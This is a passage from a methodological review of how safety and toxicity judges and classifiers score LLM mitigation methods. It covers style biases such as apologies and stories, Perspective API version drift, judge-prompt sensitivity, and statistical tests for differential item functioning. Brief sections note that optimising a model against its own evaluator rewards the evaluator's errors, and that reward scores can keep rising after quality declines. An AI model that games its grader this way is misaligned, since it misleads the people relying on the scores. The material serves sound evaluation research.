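The bottom row is weak evidence that rewording hides harm. Rates such as exactly 50% and 75% suggest that some guards rated very few answers confidently unsafe. If most of the answers were harmless, many of the unsafe scores were probably false alarms caused by the wording, and rewording would correct them. We can't tell without human labels. The same small model also decided whether each paraphrase kept its meaning, and it may have accepted some that didn't.

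In one example from the study, a guard gave the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98, but gave another refusal, "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations", a score of 0.41, low enough to count as unsafe. The missing apology or the word "unsafe" may have lowered the second score.

### Which mitigation methods produce these features?

For apologies, there is direct evidence of a link to a mitigation method. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, describe a training method from OpenAI in which a language model checks each response against simple statements, such as "Response contains a short apology". The total reward for a response c to a prompt p is

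R(p, c) = R_helpful(p, c) + Σ wᵢφᵢ(p, c)

Here R_helpful is the helpfulness score, φᵢ is mostly the estimated probability that statement i is true, and wᵢ is its weight. The researchers fitted the weights so that, when the model should refuse outright, a brief apology with no judgemental language or excess length ranks highest. The method thus trains the model to apologise in these cases, and most of Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's judges wrongly treated apologies as a sign of safety.

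Apologies have since become rare in some model families. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models and had GPT-5.5 label the style of the refusals. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, but models from early 2026 did so in 0% to 4%. A judge that rates apologetic refusals higher would therefore tend to favour an older model over a newer one that refuses just as reliably. The rate also varies within a family. Qwen3-8B apologised in 14% of its refusals and Qwen3-32B in 61%, so such a judge could favour the larger model because it apologises more often.

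Li and colleagues also found that 55% of refusals offered another topic or a safer kind of help. These offers resemble the halo artifact, which had almost no effect on win rates, so they probably won't distort a comparison even where one method produces many more of them.

For most of the other features, the link to a mitigation method is an inference from how the method works.

| Feature | Effect on judges | Method likely to produce it | Basis for the link |
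|---|---|---|---|
| Apology | Large for most 2024 judges | Training that rewards apologetic refusals | Documented in a training method; frequency measured in released models |
| Closing offer | At most 2 points of win rate | Safety fine-tuning that redirects the user | Frequency measured; cause inferred |
| Greater or lesser length | At most 2 points of win rate | Preference training; rules against long refusals | Rule documented; change in length inferred |
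| Cited source | Up to 8 points against | Training a model to support its claims | Inferred |
| Bullet points | Small | Fine-tuning for assistant-style answers | Inferred |
| Formal news style | Large for one judge of four | Fine-tuning on careful prose; filtering out informal text | Inferred |
| Story | Large for three judges of four | Fine-tuning on fictional dialogue or examples | Inferred |
| Different word choice | Large for borderline responses | Steering, rejection of samples, rewriting | Inferred |

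The features with the best-documented links therefore don't always have the largest effects. In Eiras and colleagues' experiment, a storytelling style moved the judges more than any other style, but few mitigation methods would turn ordinary answers into stories. Nearly every method changes word choice, but the evidence that paraphrases mislead judges is weaker.

These experiments show that an apology or a narrative can affect a judge's verdict, and separate studies show that some models apologise more than others. The size of the distortion in a real comparison depends on both how strongly the judge responds to style and how much the models' styles differ. None of these experiments applied a mitigation method and then measured both the change in style and the judge's errors on that output.

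### Noticing when the content changes

A judge that called every response safe would get a perfect score on all of these tests. Pinneri and Louizos ran into a version of this problem when they trained guard models to give every paraphrase of an answer the same score. When they used the average of the paraphrases' scores as the target, the label changes nearly disappeared, but the guards shifted towards calling everything safe and their accuracy on a separate benchmark fell. A more cautious target avoided this.

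Chen and colleagues require a valid judge to keep its verdict when an edit preserves the construct (invariance) and to change it when an edit alters the construct (sensitivity). The judge's criterion determines which property an edit tests, so making a text more formal can test invariance for one judge and sensitivity for another.

The researchers tested the idea on scientific overclaiming, where a single word can change whether a claim goes beyond its evidence. In the sentence "This treatment may help older patients," deleting "older" widens the claim's scope, and replacing "may help" with "helps" makes it more certain. Other edits changed only formatting, word order or formality. Three people independently judged whether each edited sentence claimed more than the original, and the researchers kept an edit only if at least two of them confirmed its intended effect.

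The seven judges kept their verdict on 94.5% of the edits that preserved the claim but changed it on only 31.9% of those that altered it. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict on the largest share of the altered claims, 56.1%, and Llama 4 Scout on the smallest, 9.3%. All seven changed their verdict more often when an edit widened the claim's scope than when it made the claim more certain, on average 38.3% of the time against 26.2%. They changed it least often when the edit removed a hedge such as "may".

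The gap between 94.5% and 31.9% partly reflects a choice in the analysis. The researchers asked each judge for a graded score and set a cut-off at which it kept at least 90% of its verdicts under harmless edits. The comparison therefore required high invariance, and a looser cut-off would have raised sensitivity but also changed more verdicts under harmless edits. The study found that judges could not combine high invariance with high sensitivity. The gap may also be narrower for toxicity, because a change from polite to abusive language is easier to notice than a missing "may".

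The human annotators often disagreed about whether a longer version of a sentence still made the same claim, which is a problem for all experiments on phrasing. The researchers had to drop both kinds of edit that added length. Some of the padding had added new claims, since a phrase like "as is well known" asserts something about the evidence. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant checked their longer rewordings only informally, so a judge's slight preference against some of them may not have been a mistake.

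Low sensitivity matters for mitigation because some methods work through small edits. A rewriting method might change "these people are liars" to "some of these people are liars", which narrows the insult, or to "these people may be liars", which hedges it. If toxicity judges share the pattern in the scientific examples, they would count narrowing as an improvement more often than hedging, even if readers found both rewrites equally offensive.

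The two rewriting approaches that Park compared would raise different problems for such a judge. Park advises evaluators to check phrase-by-phrase rewrites for remaining harm and accidental reversals of meaning, and free rewrites for excessive changes and drift from the original discourse. A phrase-by-phrase rewrite leaves most of the text unchanged, so its success can depend on one or two words, and the seven judges usually missed differences of that kind.

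## Do scores stay comparable when the classifier or its instructions change?

A toxicity score can also change when someone updates the classifier or rewords the judge's instructions, even if the text stays the same. This can make comparisons misleading when researchers score their own mitigation method but copy the scores of older methods from earlier papers. For example, the classifier in the earlier invented table flags 12.5% of a model's output when 10% of it is toxic. If an update lowered its false positive rate from 5% to 2%, it would flag 9.8% of the same output, and a mitigation method that did nothing would appear to have cut toxicity by about a fifth.

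### Rescoring old texts with a newer Perspective

In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored texts from earlier studies to test whether Perspective's scores had changed over time. Before September 2020, Perspective rated 21,744 of the prompts in RealToxicityPrompts toxic. In February 2023 it rated 11,676 toxic, a drop of 46% (the paper's text gives 49%). About 10,000 prompts lost the toxic label and 232 gained it.

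Many of the largest changes look like corrections. The score for a sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, fell from 0.87 in the old version to 0.01 in the newer one, and the score for "Are you developing an IoT product" fell from 0.78 to 0.02. Most of the biggest increases were for prompts with obscene words that the old version had missed. But scores from before and after an update aren't comparable, even when the update makes the classifier more accurate.

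Evaluators also use these scores to sort the prompts into toxic and non-toxic groups, and many kept the 2020 groups while scoring new continuations. When Pozzobon and colleagues updated the groups too, the models' measured toxicity rose, especially on toxic prompts, probably because the old toxic group included harmless prompts like the football one, which seldom lead a model to write anything toxic.

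HELM, a public benchmark, ranked 37 language models partly by the share of their continuations that Perspective flagged. It scored the models over about six months, as each one joined. Rescoring all the continuations in April 2023 changed this share for 13 models and led to 24 changes in the ranking. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd when its share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. Small changes in share could move a model many places because the models were so close together. After rescoring, less than two percentage points separated 17th place from 34th. The least toxic models mostly kept their places.

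The update also affected some mitigation methods more than others. UDDIA, a 2022 method that adjusts word probabilities as the model writes, had a published expected maximum toxicity of 0.332. Rescoring the same texts gave 0.236. A new method that scored 0.28 in early 2023 would therefore have looked better than UDDIA's published figure, even though UDDIA scored lower on the same version of Perspective.

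Pozzobon and colleagues also placed six systems on a scale from 0 for the least toxic to 1 for the most toxic. After rescoring, GPT-2 further trained on non-toxic text fell by 0.15 to 0.28 on this scale, depending on the metric. UDDIA rose by 0.11 on expected maximum toxicity but hardly changed on the share of texts flagged.

These shifts are evidence that Perspective's error rates differ between methods. If a version of Perspective has the same error rates on every method's output, the share of texts it flags is a linear function of the true toxic share. An update from one such version to another could stretch or shrink all the gaps between methods, but it would not change their positions on the 0-to-1 scale. The further-trained GPT-2 moved by 0.22 on that scale when measured by the share of texts flagged. At least one version must therefore have had different error rates on that model's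 output than on the other methods' output, perhaps because the model's toxic texts were milder or differently worded.

### One tool for labelling, filtering and grading

*Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) surveys 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Researchers used it to evaluate language models in 61 of them and to filter training data in 29. Jigsaw retrained the classifier without publishing version numbers or a changelog, and told users that it could not announce every update. Perspective also had an undocumented limit of 501 characters per text, so anyone who used it on long chatbot replies scored only the first 501 characters of each.

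Hartmann and colleagues are mainly concerned about circularity. Researchers used Perspective to label datasets, filter training text, and then score the resulting models. A model that rarely writes in a dialect because Perspective wrongly filtered it out then gets a better score as a result.

A mitigation method that optimises the same classifier score used to evaluate it benefits from the classifier's errors. A text's score can be written as s = θ + e, where θ is its true toxicity and e is the classifier's error. Selecting texts with a low s favours those with a low θ, but also those that the classifier scores too low. If θ and e are independent and normally distributed, and error makes up a quarter of the variance in scores, then on average a quarter of any improvement from this selection is error. A fall of 0.20 in the average score would then reflect a fall of only 0.15 in true toxicity.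 A method that never used the classifier could cut true toxicity by 0.17, with no change in the average error, and still score worse.

Stronger optimisation can make this worse. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how a reward model's score can keep improving during training after quality, as measured by people or separate tests, has started to decline.

However, a grader can keep working after a model is trained on its scores. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) tested probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal state. After preference training that used the probes' scores, the same probes still separated toxic from non-toxic text almost perfectly. Their AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random toxic text above a random non-toxic one, was 0.977 to 0.987. But AUC measures only whether the probe ranks one model's texts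 correctly. If training lowered every score by the same amount, AUC would stay the same, but comparing the scores with another model's would still give a wrong result.

### After Perspective closes

The Perspective API ends on 31 December 2026 and offers no help with moving to another tool. Until then, researchers can score an old method's published outputs alongside those of a new method. Afterwards nobody will be able to get a Perspective score for new text, so researchers comparing a method from 2027 with one from 2021 will have to score the outputs of both with another classifier. If the old outputs were never published, they will first have to run the old method again.

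Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can compare a replacement classifier's scores with Perspective's on those texts. They can't safely use that comparison to convert a new method's scores into Perspective scores, because the two classifiers' scores may relate differently on that method's outputs, as they did for the further-trained GPT-2. Hartmann and colleagues recommend the archive only for historical comparison.

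The replacements have related problems. Detoxify, a popular open classifier, was trained on Jigsaw's competition data, so its scores reflect Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. OpenAI's moderation service uses a model name that always points to the latest version, so its scores can also change without notice. Researchers can keep a copy of an open guard model, but its outputs still depend on the policy in the prompt, and few people track prompt changes carefully.

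### Twelve wordings of one judge prompt

*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) measured how much a judge's prompt affects its verdicts. Six models each answered 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the same answers with each of 12 prompts. All the prompts defined harm as specific, actionable information that enables the harmful behaviour. Half told the judge to assess each claim separately, and half told it to give one overall assessment. Some prompts in each half also told the judge that it was an expert.

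| Model | Lowest harmful-response rate | Highest harmful-response rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% |

A developer who used the 37.5% for DeepSeek V3 as a baseline and rescored the same answers with the most lenient prompt would report a reduction of almost two thirds. Small differences in wording caused most of the variation. Two prompts asked for a claim-by-claim assessment and told the judge it was an expert, yet they gave DeepSeek V3 rates of 13.3% and 33.3%. One called the judge "an expert in AI safety assessment" and the other "a seasoned content safety specialist".

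The order of the models mostly held across the 12 prompts. DeepSeek V3 always had the highest rate, and MiniMax M2 always had the lowest or tied for it. The average rank correlation between prompts (Kendall's tau) was 0.89, which means that switching prompts changed the order of fewer than one of the 15 pairs of models on average. GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did change places, with GLM-5's rate ranging from 7.2 points above Claude Sonnet 4.6's to 1.8 points below it, depending on the prompt.

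This stability does not make scores from different prompts comparable. DeepSeek V3's 13.3% from one prompt looks safer than Claude Sonnet 4.6's 21.9% from another, but DeepSeek V3 ranks as less safe under every prompt.

Much of the variation came from copyright requests, which made up a quarter of the set. Across the models, the harmful-response rate for these requests varied by 39.6 points, while no other category varied by more than 5.4. The definition of harm fits weapon instructions better than paraphrased book passages, so the judge had more room for interpretation on the copyright requests. The rate for harassment, the category closest to toxicity, did not vary because the judge found no harmful answers there with any prompt. The result therefore doesn't show how stable a toxicity judge would be when some answers are borderline. Zhang had no human labels, so we can't tell which prompt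 was the most accurate.

### Equivalent policies and changed definitions

A good LLM safety judge should give the same verdict when its policy is reworded without a change in meaning, but respond when the meaning changes. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested judges for both properties on records of AI agents' actions. They reworded a safety policy by changing its syntax, replacing words with synonyms or moving its exceptions to the front. Three annotators had to agree that each rewrite kept the meaning. Judges sometimes change their verdict when rerun on an identical prompt, so the researchers subtracted the rate of these changes from their results.

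| Judge | Changed verdicts on an identical rerun | Extra changes after an equivalent rewrite | Changes after a switch from strict to lenient policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

Some rewrites had larger effects than these averages. Moving the exceptions changed an extra 9.1% of DeepSeek V3.2's verdicts, and altering the syntax changed an extra 10.4% of Gemini 3 Flash's. Even adding irrelevant details to the policy, such as a version number, changed 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts, mostly from safe to unsafe.

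The problem appears milder than Weng and colleagues conclude. They say judges react to meaningful and meaningless changes with comparable strength, but in their results the lenient policy changed at least four times as many verdicts as the average rewrite did, almost all from unsafe to safe. Rewrites affected GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest judge, no more than reruns did. They still rate it "Fragile", partly because 31% of its changed verdicts came from equivalent rewrites of clear-cut cases. But that percentage does not subtract ordinary rerun noise, which may explain those changes. For three of the four smaller judges, equivalent rewrites changed an extra 3.5% to 7.6% of verdicts, which could matter when two mitigation methods are only a few points apart.

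Other judges changed too few of their verdicts when the definition of safety changed. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) gave 13 judges two altered definitions. Under one, any mention of self-harm was safe and any mention of sexual content was unsafe. Under the other, even neutral information about a sensitive topic was unsafe. On a set of prompts in four languages, the judges changed about 5% of their verdicts when they should have changed more than 15%. Removing the definition hardly affected their accuracy under the standard policy, which suggests they were mostly applying what they had learned in training.

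Differences in design explain some of the apparent contradiction between the two studies. Weng and colleagues kept the same risks, changed only how much risk was acceptable, and deliberately sampled many ambiguous cases. Alloula and colleagues used definitions that conflicted more directly with the judges' training. When they replaced the labels "safe" and "unsafe" with 1 and 2, the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts in response to the new definitions, so the judges seem to associate the word "unsafe" with a meaning learned in training.

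Two evaluators may therefore be measuring different constructs even if they give their different judge models the same written definition. Writing a new definition may also leave the measured construct unchanged.

### Replacing the judge model

Updating a judge to a newer version can also shift its scores. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested five version updates and found that all of them changed how severely the judge marked essays. Some made it harsher and others more lenient.

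Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, distinguish three kinds of change in how LLM judges score research proposals. If every score shifts but the order stays the same, an evaluator can convert old scores to the new scale. If the order changes, no conversion works and the evaluator has to rescore everything. If the new judge gives nearly everything the same score, it is unusable for that task. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although its written comments still differed from proposal to proposal. A check on average scores alone would have missed this problem.

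### What to hold fixed and record

For two scores to be comparable, the following have to match, and each evaluator has to publish them so that others can check:

- The exact version of the classifier or judge. If the provider doesn't publish versions, the scoring date is the best substitute.
- The full prompt, including the definition, the names of the labels and any header.
- The judge's settings, the number of reruns and the treatment of unreadable verdicts. Gemini 3 Flash's extra changes after a rewrite rise from 7.6% to 26.6% if unreadable verdicts count as changes.
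- The metric, including the threshold and the number of samples. HELM took five continuations per prompt and used Perspective's score for the first passage it singled out, while RealToxicityPrompts took 25 and used the score for the whole text.

The safest way to meet these conditions is to score the saved outputs of both methods together, using the same classifier and instructions. This removes differences caused by changes in either, though the methods' different styles may still affect the scores. Pozzobon and colleagues advise researchers to publish their models' outputs so that others can rescore them, and to assume that scores for unpublished outputs are out of date.

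For benchmarks that keep adding models, they recommend rescoring a fixed control set each time a model is added, and rescoring every model if the control scores change. The control set should include outputs from each kind of mitigation method, because ordinary GPT-2 text alone might not reveal an update that mainly affects the scores of detoxified models.

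## How can invariance across mitigation methods be tested?

A classifier can still show differential item functioning (DIF) when two methods' outputs are scored together. Exam developers test a question for DIF by comparing people of equal ability from different groups. The equivalent test for mitigation methods compares equally toxic outputs from different methods to see whether the classifier flags one method's outputs more often.

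### Collecting the data

For each output, the evaluator needs to know which method produced it, whether the classifier flagged it, and how toxic it is according to a separate measure, usually a human rating, which serves as the matching variable. The evaluator should use the same prompts for both methods, so that differences between their outputs don't come from different prompts. Raters should see the outputs in shuffled order, without the method's name or the classifier's result.

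A random sample from a well-mitigated model contains hardly any toxic text, so the evaluator has to send raters a larger share of the outputs that look toxic. The evaluator can select outputs by whether the classifier flagged them, provided the sampling rates for flagged and unflagged outputs are the same for both methods. If raters see half of the flagged outputs and a tenth of the others, the odds of a flag in each method's sample are five times the odds in its full set of outputs, but the ratio between the two methods' odds is unchanged. The ratio can change if the evaluator takes 100 flagged and 100 unflagged outputs from each method, because the 100 flagged outputs might be all of one method's but only a tenth of the other's. Welbl and colleagues sampled by score band, so a test on their ratings would need weights to correct for the selection.

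### The Mantel–Haenszel test by hand

Holland and Thayer (1988) applied a test from medical statistics to exam questions in *Differential Item Performance and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure*. In an invented example, raters have sorted 350 outputs from each mitigation method into three bands of toxicity.

| Human-rated toxicity | A flagged | A passed | B flagged | B passed | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
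| Low | 20 | 180 | 10 | 190 | 2.11 |
| Medium | 60 | 40 | 40 | 60 | 2.25 |
| High | 45 | 5 | 35 | 15 | 3.86 |
| All | 125 | 225 | 85 | 265 | |

The raters put the same number of outputs from methods A and B in every toxicity band. The classifier, however, flags 35.7% of A's outputs and 24.3% of B's, which makes B appear about a third less toxic. By the raters' judgement, this whole gap is differential item functioning (DIF).

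The odds of a flag are the number flagged divided by the number passed. In the low band they are 20/180 for A and 10/190 for B, which gives an odds ratio of 2.11. To combine the bands, let a and b be the numbers of A's outputs that the classifier flags and passes in a band, c and d the same numbers for B, and N the band's total. The common odds ratio is

Σ(ad/N) / Σ(bc/N)

The three terms in the numerator are 20 × 190/400 = 9.5, 60 × 60/200 = 18 and 45 × 15/100 = 6.75. Those in the denominator are 4.5, 8 and 1.75. The common odds ratio is therefore 34.25/14.25, or 2.40. Among outputs that people consider equally toxic, the odds of a flag are 2.4 times as high if A wrote the text.

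To check whether chance could explain this, the evaluator works out how many of A's outputs the classifier would flag if it ignored the method. The classifier flagged 30 outputs in the low band, and half of that band came from A, so the expected number is 15. The other bands give 50 and 40, for a total of 105, compared with 125 observed. The variance in each band is the product of its four margins (A's outputs, B's outputs, all flagged, all passed) divided by N²(N − 1), and the three variances add up to 23.6. The test statistic is

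(|125 − 105| − 0.5)² / 23.6 = 16.1

Chance alone would produce a value this large about 6 times in 100,000.

The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs large American exams, multiplies the logarithm of the odds ratio by 2.35 to put it on its own scale. Here the result has an absolute value of 2.06. ETS calls DIF large when this value is at least 1.5 and significantly greater than 1. The standard error is about 0.51, so the example narrowly qualifies. With half as many outputs and the same flag rates, the value would no longer be significantly greater than 1. Zwick (2012), in *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures*, found that this rule often fails to detect DIF even in large samples, so the absence of a "large" label doesn't establish that there is no DIF.

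A band in which one method has no outputs adds zero to both sums. If a mitigation method works so well that raters place none of its outputs in the high band, the test covers only milder text and can't measure how the classifier would score the method's rare severe failures. Jailbreaks might produce enough severe failures to test, but those failures may differ from the ones ordinary users would see.

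### Logistic regression and non-uniform DIF

A single odds ratio can miss DIF that changes direction. Suppose a classifier flags 20 of 100 mild outputs from A and 40 of 100 from B, but 80 of 100 severe outputs from A and 60 of 100 from B. The two differences cancel, so the common odds ratio is 1. *A comparison of logistic regression and Mantel-Haenszel procedures* (1993) explains that the Mantel–Haenszel test is not designed to detect this pattern.

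Logistic regression is. Let T be the human rating and let G be 0 for method A and 1 for method B. The log-odds of a flag are

β₀ + β₁T + β₂G + β₃TG

The evaluator fits this model three times. The simplest version contains only β₀ and β₁, which assumes that only toxicity affects flagging. If adding β₂ improves the fit, there is uniform DIF. If adding β₃ improves it further, the DIF is non-uniform. Evaluators commonly test each improvement by doubling the rise in log-likelihood and checking whether the result exceeds 3.84, the 5% cut-off for one extra term.

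In the worked example, B's log-odds are lower than A's by 0.75 in the low band, 0.81 in the medium band and 1.35 in the high band, so β₂ would be close to −0.88, the negative logarithm of 2.40. The widening gap may be a sign of non-uniform DIF, but with only 50 high-band outputs per method, the widening could easily be due to chance (an approximate trend test gives p ≈ 0.4).

Paek (2009), in *Three Statistical Testing Procedures in Logistic Regression*, used simulated exams to compare ways of running these tests. Testing for each kind of DIF separately detected it more often than a single test for both, usually by a few percentage points. So an evaluator who expects a constant shift, such as a fixed reduction for apologies, should test β₂ by itself.

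If a judge gives graded scores, the same three models predict the probability of a score at or below each grade. *A Primer to (Cross-Cultural) Multi-Group Invariance Testing Possibilities in R* points out that logistic DIF tests assume the instrument measures only one thing. A guard model that covers both harassment and weapons measures more than one, so each harm category needs its own ratings and test.

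### A Rasch model with several raters

Human raters and automatic judges can also share one model. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, apply a many-facet Rasch model to hate speech, which places texts, rubric questions and raters on a single scale. One version has a term for how each rater treats comments about a particular identity group. With mitigation methods in place of identity groups, it becomes

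log(p_k / p_(k−1)) = θ_n − δ_i − α_j − τ_k − β_jm

The symbols have the following meanings:

- p_k is the probability that rater j gives response n a rating of k on question i, and p_(k−1) is the probability of the next rating down.
- θ_n is the toxicity of response n.
- δ_i is the difficulty of question i, that is, how toxic a response must be before raters endorse it. A question about calls for genocide should be more difficult than one about disrespect.
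- α_j is the severity of rater j. Sachdeva and Boudol use the word for a high threshold, so a rater with a higher α gives fewer high ratings.
- τ_k is the threshold for moving from rating k − 1 to rating k.
- β_jm is the extra severity that rater j applies to responses from method m.

If β_jm is zero for every method, rater j treats the methods alike. Any other pattern is differential rater functioning. For example, suppose the right-hand side equals 1 for a certain response, which gives a judge a 73% chance of answering "toxic" to a yes-or-no question. If β is 0.5 for method B, the judge has a 62% chance of answering "toxic" to an equally toxic response from B. Because β is the same at every level of toxicity, it captures only uniform DIF.

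The model can't detect a bias that every rater shares. Each response comes from one method, so adding 0.5 to every rater's β for method B and 0.5 to θ for every response from B leaves all the probabilities the same. If all the judges were too lenient towards B, their ratings would look the same as those of fair judges reading less toxic text.

Sachdeva and Boudol deal with this by anchoring. They estimated θ and δ from human ratings alone (11,143 annotators answered ten questions about 50,070 social media comments), then kept those values fixed while estimating the remaining terms for the language models. Each β therefore measures how a judge differs from the human raters. Comparing mitigation methods this way requires new human ratings of the methods' outputs, because the existing ratings provide θ only for the social media comments.

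### Why factor analysis needs several items

Sühr and colleagues call confirmatory factor analysis arguably the most important way to test invariance. In the multi-group version, the evaluator fits the linear factor model described earlier to both methods together, then requires the loadings to be equal across methods, and finally the intercepts as well. If the fit becomes clearly worse at one step, that level of invariance fails.

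Testing invariance takes more than one toxicity score per output. With one score, two methods provide two averages, and the model has two unknowns, a shared intercept and the true difference in toxicity. Some value of that difference will always reproduce the averages exactly, so the data can never contradict the assumption of equal intercepts. Four items provide eight averages for only five unknowns, the four shared intercepts and the true difference, and the three extra averages make the assumption testable. Checking the factor structure within one method takes at least four items, because with three items, the three loadings and three error variances can always match the six variances and covariances.

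In *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers*, Sang and Stanton (2021) built a set of items of this kind for human raters. With the help of ten experts, they wrote 39 statements about a post, such as "This post shows a lack of respect for others", and grouped them into facets such as violence and slander. Their 170 annotators rated one hateful and one neutral post, because the study was about differences between people. An evaluator of mitigation methods would instead need many responses, with a few raters for each. A classifier's score could then be added as another item, and the test would show whether its intercept changes with the mitigation method while the intercepts of the human-rated items stay the same.

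Researchers judge fit with indices such as the comparative fit index (CFI), which measures how much better the model fits than one in which the items are unrelated, and the root mean squared error of approximation (RMSEA), which measures misfit relative to the model's complexity. *Measurement Invariance of Screening Measures of Anxiety, Depression, and Level of Functioning* treats a CFI above 0.90 as adequate and above 0.95 as good, and an RMSEA below 0.08 as adequate and below 0.05 as good. *Determinants of higher education teachers’ intention to use technology-based exams* follows a common rule that allows the CFI to fall by at most 0.01 and the RMSEA to rise by at most 0.015 from one step to the next. A chi-square test can also compare the steps, but in a large sample it rejects models over trivial differences.

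These cut-offs suit questionnaires better than toxicity scores, most of which are close to zero. They also aren't in units of toxicity, so a model can pass all of them even when one classifier's intercept differs between methods by two points on a percentage scale, which is as large as many of the differences developers report. The evaluator should look at the estimated intercepts as well as the fit.

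### What should the outputs be matched on?

The conclusions of all these tests depend on the matching variable. *Differential Item Functioning*, a 2026 review of detection methods, makes this point about the Mantel–Haenszel test and logistic regression, and says that neither solves the underlying measurement problem by itself.

Human ratings are the obvious measure of toxicity, but raters may also react to style. If an apology makes raters and the classifier equally lenient, their judgements will agree within every band, and the test will find no DIF, however large the shared error. If only the raters are lenient, they will put some of B's more toxic responses in the low band, and a fair classifier will seem too harsh on B. A finding of DIF therefore shows that the classifier and the raters respond differently to the two methods, but not which of them is wrong.

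More concrete rating questions can reduce the effect of tone. For example, tone is less likely to affect answers to "Does this response list the quantities needed?" than to "How harmful is this response?" A specialist could also rate the instructions after someone has removed the apologies and warnings. Removing apologies would be a mistake when rating rudeness, because they are part of what makes a text polite.

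Random mistakes by unbiased raters can create false DIF. Suppose a classifier flags 80% of toxic outputs and 5% of harmless ones, regardless of the mitigation method. Of every 1,000 outputs, 200 are toxic under method A and 20 under method B. Raters mislabel 10% of each type.

| Human label | Flagged, method A | Flagged, method B |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 148 of 260 (57%) | 19 of 116 (17%) |
| Harmless | 52 of 740 (7%) | 46 of 884 (5%) |

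The common odds ratio is about 2.6, higher than in the worked example, although the classifier treats both methods identically. The raters called 116 of B's outputs toxic, but 98 of those were harmless, and the classifier correctly passed most of them. This false DIF would disappear if the two methods had the same base rate, so the problem is worst when a mitigation method has reduced toxicity.

Using more raters reduces the false DIF. If three people label each output, make independent mistakes and decide by majority, their error rate falls from 10% to 2.8% and the false odds ratio falls from 2.6 to about 1.7. That ratio is still above 1, so an evaluator who finds moderate DIF between methods with very different base rates should first work out how much of it the raters' known disagreement would produce. A model that estimates toxicity and rating error together, such as the Rasch model,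 can partly account for the noise.

### Anchor items and purification

Exam developers rarely have an outside measure of ability, so they match pupils on their total score. An evaluator with ten toxicity classifiers could likewise match outputs on the average of the ten scores, which needs no human raters. But the matching is circular if most of the classifiers share a bias.

If eight of the ten classifiers score method B's outputs 0.10 too low and the other two are fair, B's average is 0.08 too low. An output from B with the same average as one from A is therefore actually 0.08 more toxic. On such pairs, the two fair classifiers score B's output 0.08 higher than A's, while the eight biased ones score it only 0.02 lower, so the test would single out the two fair classifiers. Leaving the classifier under test out of the average doesn't help, because the remaining nine are still mostly biased.

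Purification is the usual attempt to fix this. *Exploring differential item functioning in the SF-36* describes the routine: remove the items that show DIF from the total, test every item again with the new total, and repeat until two consecutive rounds give the same result. Zwick found that purification improves detection when most of the DIF runs in one direction but can worsen detection when the biases are balanced. She recommends it when the pattern is unknown. That advice concerns exams, where most questions are usually sound. With the ten classifiers, purification would discard the two fair ones, find no DIF among the remaining eight, and stop.

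To break the circle, an evaluator needs at least one anchor item, here a classifier that they have independent reason to believe works the same way for every mitigation method. *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021) explains that anchors make the model identifiable. Without them, an evaluator can tell from the data on the ten classifiers that eight moved relative to the other two, but not whether the eight moved or the two moved in the opposite direction. Some methods don't require known anchors, but they instead rely on an assumption, typically that most items are unbiased. That assumption is hard to justify for toxicity classifiers that learned from similar comments.

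A good anchor for toxicity might be a factual question, such as whether the response contains a slur from a fixed list or states a working dose. These anchors cover only part of the construct, and a slur list can itself be biased against a method whose outputs quote slurs to condemn them. Human ratings of a few hundred outputs are noisy but probably more useful as an anchor in most comparisons.

### Rewriting the same content

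An evaluator can keep the content fixed by rewriting A's outputs in B's style, then run the classifier on both versions. This avoids having to find outputs from A and B that are equally toxic. Eiras and colleagues used this method with three styles: bullet points, news and stories.

The analysis is simple because each output is compared with its own rewrite. Suppose the classifier flags only the original in 24 of 200 pairs, only the rewrite in 6, and gives both versions the same verdict in the other 170. If style had no effect, the 30 changed verdicts should split about evenly, and a split as uneven as 24 to 6 would happen by chance about once in 700 tries. In this example, rewriting lowered the flag rate by 9 percentage points.

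This is better evidence about the cause than a matched comparison, if the rewriting changed only the style. People need to confirm that only the style changed by labelling both versions without seeing them side by side. The evaluator also needs a control in which the same model rewrites A's outputs in A's own style, because any rewording can change some verdicts.

Rewritten outputs may not resemble real ones, because a language model that imitates B's style may exaggerate its most obvious features. The design also leaves out everything else that a mitigation method changes, such as the mix of open and veiled insults.

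The two designs are most informative together. If matched outputs show a gap of 11 points and rewriting accounts for 9 of them, the classifier is probably reacting to style. If rewriting has no effect, the cause is more likely a different mix of harmful content or bias in the human raters.

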